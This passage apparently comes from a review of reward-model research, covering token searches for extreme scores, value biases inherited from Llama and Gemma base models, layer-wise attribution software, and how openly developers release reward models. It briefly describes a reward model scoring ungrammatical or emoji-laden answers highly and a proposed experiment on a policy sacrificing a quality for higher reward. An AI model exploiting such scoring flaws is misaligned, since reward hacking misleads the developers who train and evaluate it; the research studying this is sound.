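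One-word answers are unlike most of the text that reward models learn from, which may partly explain their extreme scores. The researchers ran a limited test on longer answers, using an algorithm that repeatedly swaps tokens to raise the score. In the Gemma model from the earlier example, "LOVE" scored 4.6 by itself, but two asterisks followed by "LIFE" and a full stop scored 9.4. Many of the highest-scoring longer answers were ungrammatical or full of emojis. A policy trained with a KL penalty would seldom write them, but they show that a reward model can give a bad answer a high score.

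### Tracing values to the base model

The contrast between "love" and "freedom" led to *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. The researchers wrote 54 versions of the original question and sorted the answers with word lists that psychologists use to study values. On average, five of the ten highest-scoring tokens in the Gemma reward models were about relationships and none were about achievement or control. In the Llama reward models, an average of 3.7 were about relationships and 2.3 were about achievement or control.

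The same difference already existed in the language models underneath, both before and after their developers had fine-tuned them to follow instructions. To measure it, the researchers treated the logarithm of the ratio between two models' probabilities as a reward, much as DPO does. By itself, this ratio gives extreme values to junk tokens that neither model would ever write, so they weighted it by how likely the token was:

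weighted score = ½ × (p + q) × ln(q / p)

Here p is a token's probability in Gemma and q is its probability in Llama. A word with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.6 scores 0.4 × 1.10, or 0.44. A junk token with a probability of one in a million in Llama, a thousand times its probability in Gemma, scores about 0.000003.

In a comparison of a 3B Llama with a 2B Gemma, "Freedom" had the highest score of all tokens, and "Love" had the lowest apart from a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, which ranged from 1B to 70B parameters. The gap generally widened with model size, so a larger base model doesn't seem to remove the bias.

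The researchers then trained reward models from both base models with identical data and settings. On Skywork's 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed only during about the first third of training and never closed. In runs with other data, it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to bring the Llama and Gemma models close together. In a smaller test with Qwen, whose preference for relationship words was even stronger than Gemma's, 100,000 comparisons were not enough.

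These experiments give stronger evidence than the survey of public reward models because only the base model differed between the paired runs. Reward models with similar RewardBench scores also differed in their values, so measuring accuracy can miss these differences. When developers choose a base model for its performance, they also choose some of the reward model's preferences.

### Looking inside the network

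Nadaf wrote software for studying how a reward model arrives at its score. Each layer of the network adds its output to the hidden state that the scalar head finally turns into a score. Setting aside a final normalisation step, the score is therefore an exact sum:

score = w·h₀ + w·c₁ + w·c₂ + … + b

Here w is the head's list of weights, h₀ is the hidden state before the first layer, each c is the output of one component, and b is a constant. The dot means to multiply matching numbers and add the products. A component raises the score by pushing the hidden state in the direction defined by the weights. An ordinary language model has a separate direction for each of tens of thousands of tokens, so researchers would have to choose which token to explain.

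Nadaf applied the method to two 8B reward models, Skywork's Llama model and ArmoRM, using about 695 pairs from RewardBench. Each model has 32 layers with two components per layer. Adding up the components' contributions layer by layer, starting from the first, shows how early each model separates the better response from the worse one. In the Skywork model, the total reached half of the final score gap between the two responses only about 90% of the way through the layers. In ArmoRM, which combines scores for 19 separate objectives, it reached half between 64% and 78% of the way through, depending on the type of prompt.

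A large contribution does not prove that a component causes the preference. To test this, Nadaf ran the model on the preferred response, replaced one component's output with its output on the rejected response, and measured how much the score changed. These changes did not match the contributions. For one pair of responses, the last layer contributed most to the Skywork model's score, at 5.6 points, but replacing its output had almost no effect. Replacing the first layer's output changed the score most, by 30.3 points. Across three pairs, the rank correlation between contribution and score change averaged −0.26 for Skywork and −0.03 for ArmoRM.

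Nadaf's explanation is that other parts of the network can make up for a missing late component, while everything depends on the early ones. That can't fully explain the last layer, because no later layer can compensate for it. Perhaps the last layer adds nearly the same amount to both responses, so swapping its outputs would change little.

The sample is also very small, with one pair for each of three types of prompt. The software's built-in bias tests use only one to three pairs each. They suggest that Skywork penalises a confident tone and ArmoRM rewards it, but two pairs cannot establish that. Nadaf describes these results as rough indications and presents the software, not the experiments, as the main contribution. HARVE's edits to the scalar head are one practical use of the same direction.

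### What developers disclose

This kind of analysis requires a reward model's weights, which some companies have released. Frick and colleagues tested Nvidia's 340B reward model in 2024, and three of the ten models that Christian and colleagues studied came from Skywork. Christian and colleagues therefore overstated the case when they wrote in 2025 that no major company or nonprofit lab had openly released a reward model, although Meta, Mistral AI and Google had released many language models. Their statement is more accurate for the companies behind the best-known chatbots.

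| Reward model | Size | Public weights | Public preference data |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, InstructGPT, 2022 | 6B | No | No |
| Anthropic, 2022 | Up to 52B | No | Yes |
| OpenAI, GPT-4, 2023 | Not disclosed | No | No |
| Meta, Llama 2, 2023 | Up to 70B; final choice not disclosed | No | Only the part from public sources |
| Nvidia, Nemotron-4, 2024 | 340B | Yes | Yes |
| Skywork-Reward, 2024 | 8B and 27B | Yes | Yes |
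| Allen Institute for AI, RewardBench 2, 2025 | 8B and 70B | Yes | Yes |

OpenAI disclosed less about GPT-4's reward model than about InstructGPT's, while Nvidia, Skywork and the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit lab, released both weights and data. The most open releases come from developers whose chatbots have relatively few users. Anthropic's published comparisons have helped other developers, including the team behind Rufus-Air, but they can't show which responses the company's current reward models score highly.

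Partial disclosure leaves important questions open, such as how much weight users' ratings had in the GPT-4o update. Some companies have let the public RewardBench leaderboard list scores for their private reward models, but Lambert and colleagues left those scores out of their paper because other researchers could not reproduce them. Researchers also couldn't use a benchmark score to do the kind of search that found the low scores for minority groups.

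### Why reward models receive less attention

Reward models receive less attention than they might for several possible reasons, of which lack of access is the best documented. Christian and colleagues say researchers have published little about reward models largely because few were public. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* links the recent growth in attention to the release of more preference data, model weights and benchmarks. The timing supports this link, although growing interest may also have encouraged developers to release more.

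Nadaf reports that the standard tools for looking inside language models end by converting hidden states into token probabilities. A scalar reward model has no layer that does this, so researchers had to adapt the tools first. This helps explain why internal analysis is rare, but it does not affect behavioural tests, which need only the scores.

Reward models may also receive less attention because users never deal with them directly. People can share a strange answer from a chatbot, but they can't see the score that encouraged it. This explanation is plausible, but it is inferred from how RLHF works.

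Commercial secrecy is also an inferred explanation. A company that has paid for a large set of comparisons, as Meta did for Llama 2, has a motive to keep them from competitors. Releasing a reward model would give away some of the value of those comparisons, because others could use the model to label their own data. But companies don't always keep such data secret, and Anthropic and Nvidia have both published data they paid for.

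Developers also replace reward models quickly, as Anthropic did in its weekly rounds. Christian and colleagues say that developers typically treat them as "disposable intermediaries". This practice is well documented, but there is little evidence that it makes researchers less interested in reward models. Quick replacement is also a weak reason to ignore them, because the inherited values appeared across several versions and sizes of the same model family.

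Scalar reward models may attract less research because they return only a number, which gives readers no reasons to examine and may seem less interesting than a chatbot's answer. This explanation is a guess, and there is a good argument against it. Nadaf argues that the single number makes internal analysis easier, since researchers have one quantity to explain instead of about 50,000 token probabilities. Preference data also supplies ready-made pairs for experiments.

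Verifiable rewards can't explain the original neglect of reward models, because Lambert and colleagues complained about it in March 2024, about ten months before DeepSeek released R1, and research on reward models grew afterwards. Verifiable rewards may since have drawn some researchers away from reward models, but that is again an inference. There is better evidence that DPO and similar methods, which need no separate reward model, have had this effect. Malik and colleagues note reports that these simpler methods often work better, and Christian and colleagues say that their spread leaves the future of reward models uncertain.

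### Whether testing the policy is enough

Frick and colleagues write that, in principle, "only the downstream LLM performance matters". A reward model exists to train a policy, and a bias that never reaches the policy does no harm to its users. Which biases reach the policy depends on the starting model, the training prompts and the KL penalty as well as on the reward model's scores. Testing the finished policy measures the combined effect of all these factors, most of which are left out when the reward model is tested alone.

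Frick and colleagues built a benchmark for reward models because testing the policies trained with them is expensive. They could afford to train policies with only nine reward models. Four of these policies received slightly lower ratings than the original Llama model, although the differences were within the margin of error. Even a clear drop would not have shown whether the reward model, the prompts or the training method caused it, so a developer would not have known which to change.

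Tests of a policy can also miss problems that nobody thought to look for, as OpenAI's tests did before the GPT-4o update. A reward model can score any text, including answers the policy rarely produces, so researchers can search for extreme scores without knowing what they will find. Christian and colleagues also tried to infer values from the next-word probabilities of fine-tuned policies, but common words such as "The" and "A" dominated the results. They acknowledge that different prompts might have worked better.

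The case for inspecting reward models would be much stronger if inspection could predict a policy's faults before training. Neither of the studies by Christian's group trained a policy against the reward models it examined, so they don't show which of the biases would have reached users. Nadaf proposes an experiment to test whether such predictions are accurate. Researchers would develop a reward model without checking one quality, use the software to predict which quality a policy would sacrifice for a higher score, and then train a policy with PPO to see whether it did.
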